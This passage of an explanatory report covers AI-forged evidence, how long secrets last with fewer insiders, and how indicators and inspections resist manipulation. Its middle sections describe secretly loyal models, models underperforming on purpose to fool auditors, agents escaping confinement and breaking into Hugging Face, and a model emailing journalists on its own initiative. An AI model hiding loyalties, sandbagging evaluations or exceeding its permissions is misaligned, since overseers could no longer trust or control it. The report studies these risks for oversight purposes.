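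- Too many patients had ages ending in 7 or 8.

The last check resembles the test for round percentages in Russian elections, since people and language models both tend to favour certain digits. But anyone who knows about these checks can ask a model to avoid the flaws they detect. In a later study, Taloni's team gave a model more detailed instructions, and its invented data contained fewer flaws. A forger can also run the checks privately and keep correcting the data until it passes.

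Checks against outside facts are harder to pass with invented data. A fake household survey could have flawless digits and sensible relationships between income and spending, but an auditor could still visit 50 of the addresses. The government would then have to make sure that the right people lived there and gave the right answers. There is no well-documented case of a government inventing survey records with AI, though good forgeries are also the least likely to be found.

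### Forged leaks

There is better evidence of AI being used to forge documents. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign that used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, according to The Record. The operators also ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, and its local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Some of the campaign's claims spread so widely that officials publicly denied them. OpenAI also banned the accounts of Iranian operators who had used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

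AI was only part of these operations. A forged document also needs somebody credible to publish it, so the Russian operators needed a research centre and the Iranian operators needed journalists' identities. Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's account, and the company can see only what people do with its own models. An operator who downloads an open model and runs it privately leaves no record with OpenAI or anyone else.

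The evidence that someone has actually used AI for these purposes is much thinner than the evidence that it would work:

| What is faked | Known use by governments, companies or their agents | Use by unknown people | Shown only in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments | Broadband campaign, from templates; letters in California through a platform with AI tools | Vaping responses, probably by a simple program | AI comments making up most of a consultation |
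| Posts and articles | Chinese officials, by hand | Many anonymous accounts | Not needed, since real cases exist |
| Survey answers | No well-documented case | Some paid respondents use AI | Reversing the result of a poll |
| Datasets | No well-documented case with AI | Unknown | An invented clinical trial |
| Leaked documents | Russian operators with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI | Unknown | Not needed, since a real case exists |

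The blank areas in the table are only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Investigators found the comments and posts because the people behind them reused templates, used stolen addresses or kept emails that later leaked. Someone who used AI to avoid reusing templates would appear in the table only if they made one of the other mistakes.

### When real evidence looks fake

The more people hear about AI fakes, the easier it becomes to dismiss a genuine recording as one. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". If there are two convincing fakes for every 100 genuine recordings of officials misbehaving, a listener who can't tell them apart should think a new recording is 98 percent likely to be real. If there are 50 fakes for every 100, the figure falls to 67 percent.

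In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling reports of their scandals misinformation. In five experiments, they showed such reports to more than 15,000 American adults, some of whom then read a false denial from the politician. When the report was text, the denial won the politician more support than saying nothing or apologising. When it was a video, the denial had little effect.

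The experiments ended before most people had seen realistic AI video, so politicians may find it easier to dismiss a video today. Warnings about fakes may make it easier still. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that warning people about faked political videos did not help them identify fakes, but made them more likely to disbelieve real ones.

Politicians have already dismissed damaging recordings as fake. In 2023, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption in leaked recordings. He said the recordings were fabricated. The news organisation Rest of World asked experts to examine two of them. The experts judged one authentic but could not determine whether the other was.

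In September 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said it was probably made by AI, although his press office had already confirmed that the video was real and showed a contractor at work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

The press office's statement settled the matter because it came from the people who controlled the building. People in that position usually have no reason to help. A government accused of beating a prisoner can call the video fake and refuse to release footage from its own cameras. Venezuela's government did much the same with the opposition's tally sheets in 2024. The opposition could respond because it had thousands of sheets for outsiders to examine, but someone with a single phone recording has much less evidence to offer.

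## Does AI let fewer people keep a bigger secret?

AI could let fewer people keep a bigger secret, because it can do work that used to need many employees, any of whom might refuse or talk. There is no documented case of a leader using AI this way to gain power, and the argument that a leader could do so is still partly a forecast.

Insiders have exposed some of the best-hidden uses of power. Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's collection of phone records, and World Bank staff reported the false data in *Doing Business*. If AI had been doing their jobs, both secrets might have lasted longer.

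### What replacing people would change

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. Any of these people can refuse or tell someone what is happening. Forethought argues that AI workers could remove both checks. The argument has three parts, and each could be right even if the others are wrong.

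AI could make secrets easier to keep partly because fewer people would know them. AI companies currently need many researchers, who need access to the best models to do their work. If AI takes over the research, a few executives might be the only people who know what the newest model can do. Forethought expects companies to let fewer employees use the most dangerous abilities, often for good safety reasons, while a chief executive could demand unmonitored access in the name of productivity. A small group could also use AI to develop weapons without engineers who might report the project. A system that does whatever its user asks would be enough for all of this, even without any special loyalty.

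Human staff can also refuse orders, but an institution could openly build AI that obeys its leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers reject these limits because they would reduce productivity. The system will then carry out legal orders that a decent engineer would have refused. In another, an army trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because the public and other officials would object. But it worries that leaders might get such AI anyway, especially in a war or other emergency.

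The remaining part is secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its declared purpose. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, who could order obedient AI workers to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to later ones until governments and armies were using models that secretly served the executive. Experiments have produced models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But in 2025 Forethought described this kind of deception as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to add a secret loyalty to a prominent model without anyone noticing.

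Detection may improve as fast as concealment, but Forethought worries that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to a model's training data. A secretly loyal model could also do badly on purpose when outsiders test it, so they would underestimate what its owner could do.

### How long can a secret last?

The physicist David Robert Grimes developed a model that puts rough numbers on the advantage of having fewer insiders, meaning people who know the secret. He wanted to show that a hoax such as a faked moon landing, which he thought would have involved 411,000 people, could not have stayed hidden for long. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used two formulas:

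φ = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

L = 1 − e<sup>−φt</sup>

N is the number of insiders, and p is each insider's chance of exposing the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident. φ is the resulting rate of leaks per year, and L is the chance that the secret has leaked after t years.

Suppose p is 4 in a million. With 10,000 insiders, φ is about 0.039, so φt is about 0.39 after ten years and the chance of exposure is 32 percent. With 100 insiders it is only 0.4 percent. The table compares this with the highest rate that Grimes estimated:

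| Insiders | Exposed within ten years, if p is 4 in a million | Exposed within ten years, if p is 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 32% | Over 99.9% |

Grimes took his rates from three American scandals. The NSA, which had 30,000 staff, ran its internet surveillance for about six years before Snowden exposed it. The Public Health Service, with 6,700 staff, withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. The FBI's forensic laboratories had about 500 staff and relied on unsound methods for at least six years after the agency had evidence of the problem. Grimes assumed that each secret had reached a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated p from that. It was about 4 in a million for the first two cases and 245 in a million for the FBI.

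His original formula gave absurd results when the number of insiders changed. Suppose 10,000 people know a secret for five years, and only 100 know it after that. The formula gives about an 18 percent chance of exposure within five years but only 0.4 percent within ten, even though the chance that a secret has already leaked cannot fall over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced φt with a running total of φ over the whole period, which gives about 18 percent after ten years as well. The results for a constant number of insiders, including those in the table, did not change.

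The correction matters for AI because employees don't forget a secret when a company replaces them. If 10,000 people know a secret and the company dismisses 9,900 of them, all 10,000 still know it, and many now have a grievance. Grimes thought that removing insiders quickly would probably cause panic and make leaks more likely. AI would therefore protect new secrets much better than old ones.

The percentages are unreliable because they come from only three cases, whose rates differ about sixtyfold. All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that never did could make leaks look too common. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias, but thought his rate was still probably too low because he had counted each organisation's whole staff as insiders. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about the program, the same calculation would give a rate 100 times as high.

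Grimes also treated insiders as independent and alike. But a leader can choose the 100 most loyal people, so the average chance that an insider leaks (p) would fall along with the number of insiders (N). One person who speaks out may also encourage others. And the model assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, although Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI laboratory's methods before the scandal became public.

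The comparison between large and small groups is more reliable than any of the percentages. If leaks are rare, a secret with a hundredth as many insiders is about a hundredth as likely to be exposed, unless the people who remain are more likely to talk. Organizations can also reduce the number of insiders without AI. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know they were helping to build a bomb, because the army told them only what they needed for their own tasks. AI would make the most difference when a secret can't be divided up like this because the people doing the work have to understand it.

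### What could still expose a small group?

A company can log an AI agent's instructions, actions and often its reasoning, and an investigator could search those logs years later, whereas human conspirators can talk in a corridor and leave no record. But the company controls the logs, and they only help if somebody reads them. Koch et al. (2026) say in an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, even after catching them escaping their confinement.

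According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed that attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI also kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Neither incident was a plot by OpenAI's leaders, but both show that a secret that affects outsiders can come out even if no insider talks. Grimes's model leaves this out because he counted only leaks from inside. A secret loyalty that nobody has used yet would not be exposed this way, because it would have no victims to notice it.

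AI models might refuse to help keep a secret, or might report what they see. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities about apparent wrongdoing by its users when its instructions encouraged it to take the initiative. If a model reliably refuses, a workforce of its copies could be harder to corrupt than a human one, because a leader could not look for a more willing copy. But if the model complies, every copy will probably comply, whereas 10,000 employees would each decide separately.

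The developer decides how a model behaves, so executives could retrain it or use one of the versions with few safeguards that some employees already have. Forethought recommends that companies train AI research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and that they build security that works even against senior executives. Outsiders would need a way to check that a company had done this.

Investigators can use AI too. Meduza's journalists used it to count Russian voters, but they needed leaked video to do it. Investigators also usually have to work with released models, while the company they are investigating may have a stronger one. Companies control the logs, the models' behaviour and access to the best AI. They have the least control over what outsiders can see of their data centres, including from satellites, but outsiders can't see what the computers inside are doing.

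### How well does the law protect AI whistleblowers?

When there are fewer insiders, each one's willingness to speak matters more. In Grimes's model, a secret known to 10,000 insiders has a 32 percent chance of exposure. For 100 insiders to produce the same chance, each would have to be 100 times as likely to leak. Legal protection could make people more willing to report wrongdoing, and dismissals could make them less willing.

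In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that OpenAI backed down after media coverage, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company as saying a thorough investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Koch, Balesni says he was told OpenAI no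 longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

OpenAI has published little evidence for its account, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers fear that their dismissal will discourage others from raising concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because most employees can't check it either.

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that one federal law protects people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it covers only government employees. Private-sector workers generally have protection only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the most serious AI risks are not illegal.

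The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI workers. It would cover former as well as current employees (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025), which would help if a company had replaced the people who knew its secrets. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that the bill could still leave out contractors who test companies' models. In June 2026 senators proposed a nearly identical text that covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for Congress to pass the act.

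Some states offer whistleblowers partial protection. California's SB 53 protects warnings about safety only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. New York's protection is broader than most states' because it covers more than reports of lawbreaking. In September 2026 its attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

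These laws focus on physical danger and lawbreaking, so they may not fit a case of concentrated power. An engineer who discovered that a model secretly favoured the chief executive might struggle to show that 50 people could be hurt. The "substantial and specific" standard would probably be easier to meet, especially if an army planned to use the model.

Whistleblower laws can't help if hardly any insiders remain, but governments could add insiders. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require a certain level of human oversight. They also report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That would give more people a chance to notice a secret, but the developers would be hiring their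 own auditors, as industrial plants in Gujarat once did.

### Which steps have evidence?

| Step in the argument | Evidence by December 2026 | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders expose secrets | Many documented cases, but no reliable rate | How often the people who remain would speak |
| AI replaces insiders | AI already does some of the companies' research | Only a few people will know what the best models can do |
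| AI obeys orders that people would refuse | Developers can change what their models refuse to do | Armies or governments will use AI that puts a leader above the law |
| AI serves someone secretly | Shown in experiments, with no known real case | A leader will do this in a widely used model, and auditors will miss it |

The forecasts in the table depend on one another. A secret loyalty is much harder to insert while hundreds of researchers work on a model, so a fall in the number of people who understand a company's best models would be an early warning. That number still seems large. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that responds to the statement,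 would have a federal testing unit track how far AI systems research and develop new models on their own. That tracking would show how much of the work still needs people, but not how many of them know what their company's leaders are doing with the results.

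## Can indicators be designed to resist manipulation?

Good design can make an indicator much harder to manipulate, but it can't protect one from a ruler who is free to expel the inspectors or rewrite the law. In an Indonesian experiment, the share of road-building money that went missing fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percent when village officials knew an audit was certain. Unlike many rulers, those officials couldn't send the auditors away.

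### What makes an indicator hard to fake

Faking some signals would require giving up more than the faker would gain. If a president loses a court case over a favourite project and then abandons the project, the court is probably a real constraint, because a president who was only pretending to be constrained would still lose the project. A new human rights commission is weaker evidence, since a powerless one costs little more than its salaries. Signals that are hard to fake are rare, and a court may go years without such a case. A president may also sacrifice a minor project to look constrained.

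Assessors have less reason to please a government or company that doesn't appoint or pay them, as the experiment with Gujarat's auditors showed. But whoever pays them instead may also want something. World Bank staff, for example, altered China's data because the Bank needed the Chinese government's support. Outside assessors may also know less about a country than local experts do.

An indicator is harder to manipulate if it draws on several independent sources, because a manipulator has to corrupt each one separately. A government can falsify its growth rate, for example, but not the night lights that satellites record. Extra sources cost money, and they sometimes disagree even when nobody has tampered with them, which lets a ruler quote the most flattering one.

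Missing data should count as a warning, because otherwise a government can raise its score by hiding its worst results. Suppose Halvia, the invented country from earlier, scores 6, 6, 5 and 1 on four measures of constraint, for an average of 4.5. If it withholds the 1 and the index averages the rest, its score rises to 5.7. Scoring any missing figure as a 1 removes that gain but also penalises poor countries that can't afford to collect the data. A fairer rule would penalise only governments that used to publish a figure or could easily do so, though someone would have to judge which figures a government could easily publish.

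Random inspection lets a few inspectors deter cheating at many sites, because nobody knows which sites they will visit. But the inspectors need the right to enter every site, and they can still miss rare falsification.

### How many sites should inspectors visit?

Suppose a government has declared 100 sites and falsified the records at five of them. Inspectors visit 20 at random. The chance that they miss the first falsified site is 80/100. If they do, the chance that they also miss the second is 79/99, and so on:

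P(miss all five) = (80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

The inspectors therefore have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one falsified site. If the same five sites stay falsified and the inspectors draw a new sample of 20 each year, their chance of having found at least one reaches 97 percent within three years.

| Sites inspected | Chance of finding one, if five are falsified | Chance of finding it, if only one is |
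|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 10% |
| 20 | 68% | 20% |
| 45 | 95% | 45% |

Random inspection is much more likely to catch widespread cheating than to find a single secret site, and one such site may be all a ruler needs.

Advance notice can reduce the 68 percent chance of detection to zero. If officials learn which 20 sites the inspectors have chosen, they can correct the records there or move the falsification elsewhere. Even a hotel booking could reveal the list. A government can do equally well by putting only the five falsified sites off limits, because inspectors could visit the other 95 and find nothing.

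The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they see. If they recognise only half, the probability falls from 68 to 41 percent. It assumes too that the list of 100 sites is complete, since a random draw cannot pick a site that isn't on it.

### When two indicators share one source

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a government has corrupted its statistical office, which would ruin every indicator that uses the office's data. Each indicator also has a separate 10 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own. A single indicator then fails 28 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). The table compares indicators that share the office's data with indicators that fail just as often but independently:

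| Number of indicators | All fail, if they share the source | All fail, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 2.2% |

Even 50 indicators that shared the source would all fail together at least 20 percent of the time, and their agreement would make the false result more convincing. An observer can guard against this by tracing each indicator back to whoever first recorded the number, instead of counting how many organisations publish it.

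*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that testing pupils on more subjects does not stop cheating if they can cheat on all the tests in the same way.

### Should the measure be secret?

Manheim discusses four strategies against gaming, one of which is diversification, or using several measures. Diversification also reduces the pressure to neglect whatever a single measure leaves out. But each new measure can be gamed in its own way, and the designer has to work out how.

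Evaluators can also keep a measure secret. People can't game a measure they don't know about, but if they understand its purpose, they still have a reason to pursue it. They tend to work out the measure as they see who gets rewarded, and officials may leak it if a good result would reflect well on them. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when evaluators use them once and then replace them, as schools do with exam questions.

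Randomisation leaves part of an indicator to chance. A lender could publish ten measures of constraint and draw lots at the end of the year to decide how much each will count. A government that had perfected its scores on three of them might find that those three barely mattered. The drawback is that the draw may give the most weight to the least important measure, and a government that loses money as a result will call the process unfair.

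Evaluators can also choose part of the measure after seeing the results, which lets them discard anything that looks gamed. But this gives them dangerous discretion, such as Simeon Djankov had when he left Azerbaijan's reforms out of the World Bank's ranking. Manheim suggests limiting such choices to part of the measure, making the process transparent and leaving the decision to someone who isn't directly involved.

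Secrecy is a particular problem for indicators of power, because people who rate governments by a secret standard hold unaccountable power themselves. A government with a bad score couldn't contest it, and citizens couldn't tell whether someone had bribed the raters. Publishing the standard avoids these problems, but governments then know exactly what to fake.

Part of the solution is to make the secrecy temporary. Inspectors can publish their method in advance, keep the choice of sites secret until they arrive, and publish the sites and findings afterwards. They can also leave a sealed list of the sites with a court or a rival institution, so they can't change it later to suit the result. Temporary secrecy doesn't work for facts that must stay secret, such as a witness's name or the shops where statisticians collect prices every month. For those, a second group of outsiders needs to be able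 to check the raters' work.

### Indonesia's road audits

In 2003 and 2004, the economist Benjamin Olken tested whether audits reduce corruption in 608 Indonesian villages. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, under a national programme that typically gave a village about $8,800. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, describes the design:

1. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. Olken randomly selected subdistricts in which every village learned, before construction began, that the agency would definitely audit its road. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.
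2. After construction, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes in each road to measure the materials. Nobody had told the villagers that they were coming. The team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages.
3. Olken compared the engineers' estimate of the cost with what the village said it had spent. He had four short test roads built to learn how much sand and rock normally goes missing without any theft.

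The missing share was 27.7 percent without the promised audit and 19.2 percent with it. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.058), but stronger when Olken includes smaller works such as culverts. His estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points.

These audits worked despite advance notice because the agency covered every village in the group, so officials had no unaudited road to steal from instead. Some of the misuse seems to have shifted to hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. About 30 percent of all households surveyed had such work. The audits did not clearly help other well-connected villagers get jobs. Olken thinks this points to favouritism rather than officials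 wanting workers they trusted when facing an audit, though he doesn't consider it proof.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly failures to follow procedure, such as missing receipts. They seldom found proof of theft, so officials had more reason to expect embarrassment than prison.

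J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* notes that many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. The agency could still help, perhaps because it answered to the central government and not to the villages.

Olken also sent hundreds of villagers invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but the total amount missing barely changed. Using his data, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that encouraging villagers to take part reduced missing money only where there was no audit. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they expect auditors to do it. If so, two checks that look independent can weaken each other, and adding an auditor may protect less than the designer expects.

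### How Iraq changed nuclear inspections

Nuclear safeguards combine several of these principles. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Its inspectors check the records against the material, seal containers and install cameras. A country can object to individual inspectors, but it doesn't choose or employ them.

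Before 1991 the IAEA's safeguards system concentrated on the sites that countries declared. Iraq appeared to comply fully with its obligations, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002), but after the Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had an advanced weapons programme. PNNL, an American government laboratory, says that Iraq and North Korea helped show that the IAEA was not equipped to detect undeclared activities. Checking declared material more carefully would not have solved this problem.

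The inspectors found the Iraqi programme only after a military defeat forced the country to let them search. They also needed help deciding where to look. National governments held what little extra information existed and gave the inspectors edited versions, as the IAEA recalled in 1992. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq denied any work on nuclear weapons until the seventh inspection, in October 1991, and had tried to hide or destroy the evidence. It released much more information in 1995 after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected.

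The IAEA responded with new rules, including a 1997 agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can test dust for traces of undeclared work. These powers make it harder for a country to hide a site by leaving it off its list of declared sites. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it.

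A government's claims are much easier to check when it wants to be believed. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and secretly dismantled them by 1991, according to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute. The government was then willing to help inspectors confirm that the weapons were gone.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nobody can copy uranium, so if 20 kilograms leave a store, inspectors can find the loss by weighing what remains. A trained AI model is a file, so a company can copy it to another data centre without anything going missing from the first.

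Nuclear work leaves physical traces. Particles of enriched uranium can stay on surfaces for years and reveal their level of enrichment. By contrast, a chip that has trained a forbidden AI model looks the same as one that has not, and the only record of the work may be a log that the owner can delete.

Thresholds for training compute go out of date as training methods improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall much from year to year. The IAEA has long used 8 kilograms as its benchmark for plutonium.

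Nuclear safeguards also have a different purpose, which is to detect whether a country is diverting material to a bomb. They aren't meant to show whether one person has control, which is the main question for concentrated power. An inspector could confirm every chip in a data centre and still not know whether its owner's board can overrule the chief executive.

The comparison works best for the chips and buildings. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to make and need a great deal of electricity and cooling. No treaty lets international inspectors enter AI data centres, but outsiders can photograph them from space.

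### What cooling towers reveal about AI

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese company Huawei built it at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The estimate had four steps:

1. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the amount of cooling shows roughly how much power the chips can use. Four buildings had enough for 286 megawatts in total.
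2. They looked for signs of activity. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears from moving fans suggested that three of the four buildings were running.
3. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer what was inside, arriving at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.
4. They converted these into the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

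This is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the range would be about 12 percent, so the gap between the two sites is large anywhere in the range.

The estimate depends partly on Huawei's own disclosures, which supplied the chips' speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the whole district. If either figure is false, the result could shift, but neither error is likely to be large enough to hide a fourteenfold difference.

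Satellite and aerial images have contradicted several companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, although the company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had permits for 15. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported in January 2026 that Colossus 2, a separate data centre, had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, despite claims that it had reached 1 gigawatt.

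Making capacity look larger in satellite images is expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts construction at $12 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, so a decoy as large as the working part of Horinger would cost about $2 billion. But a company or government secretly gathering power wants to look weaker, and hiding capacity may be much cheaper. It could spread its chips across many small buildings, or use a design with no visible cooling equipment, as some Amazon data centres do. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and says that sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

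Cooling equipment shows how much power a building could use, not how much it is using. Electricity records would help measure actual use, and satellites that measure heat might too. But training a new model, answering customers' questions and sorting citizens' messages for a security service can all use the same 170 megawatts, so the amount of power used doesn't show what the computing is for.

It can be just as hard to tell who controls the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another Chinese site, about 50% larger than Horinger, whose chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Even if outsiders could confirm the owner, they would need contracts, access records or testimony from insiders to learn who can give orders about how the chips are used, and who can refuse them.

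### What if the ruler expels the inspectors?

Iran told the IAEA in 2025 about a uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan but has not let inspectors see it. It has also kept them away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The agency is increasingly concerned about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States and three European countries accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replies that it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). A government could say this whether or not it was hiding a weapon, so the refusal is a warning sign but doesn't prove that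 Iran is hiding one.

Iraq shows the harm that can follow when missing data is treated as evidence of wrongdoing. After inspectors left in 1998, the IAEA could only check once a year on some natural and low-grade uranium it had already sealed, according to a statement published by the Acronym Institute. With so little inspection data, American officials claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no sign of this. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003, and they found no active programme either. Missing data should prompt a closer investigation, and the findings should then count for more than the earlier lack of data.

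A ruler can weaken every one of the design principles, but not equally:

| Principle | If the ruler expels inspectors | If the ruler changes the law |
|---|---|---|
| Signals that are expensive to fake | Still useful if outsiders can observe them | Old signals lose value, as when a court that once defeated the government loses its powers |
| Measurers the ruler neither appoints nor pays | They lose access but keep their earlier records | The ruler can take over domestic bodies, but not foreign ones |
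| Sources that fail independently | Satellites and trading partners' records survive | One law can silence all the domestic sources together |
| Random inspection | Stops completely | The ruler can exempt the sites that matter |
| Missing data counted as a warning | Gives a warning at once, but doesn't reveal the cause | The ruler can abolish the duty to report, so that nothing is officially missing |

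Outsiders can protect the last principle by keeping their own list of what a government should publish, so that the list doesn't shrink when the government repeals a reporting law. Lenders can also agree in advance to suspend loans if inspectors lose access. This gives rulers a financial reason not to expel inspectors, but some will do it anyway. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

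A ruler can obstruct inspectors without expelling them. Officials could delay a visa, declare a building a military site or say they have lost a key on the day of the visit, and each excuse would sound reasonable. A company could do the same to evaluators it has invited, or let their contract expire. Inspectors can make this obstruction easier to notice by publishing every request for access, how long they waited and what they were not allowed to see.
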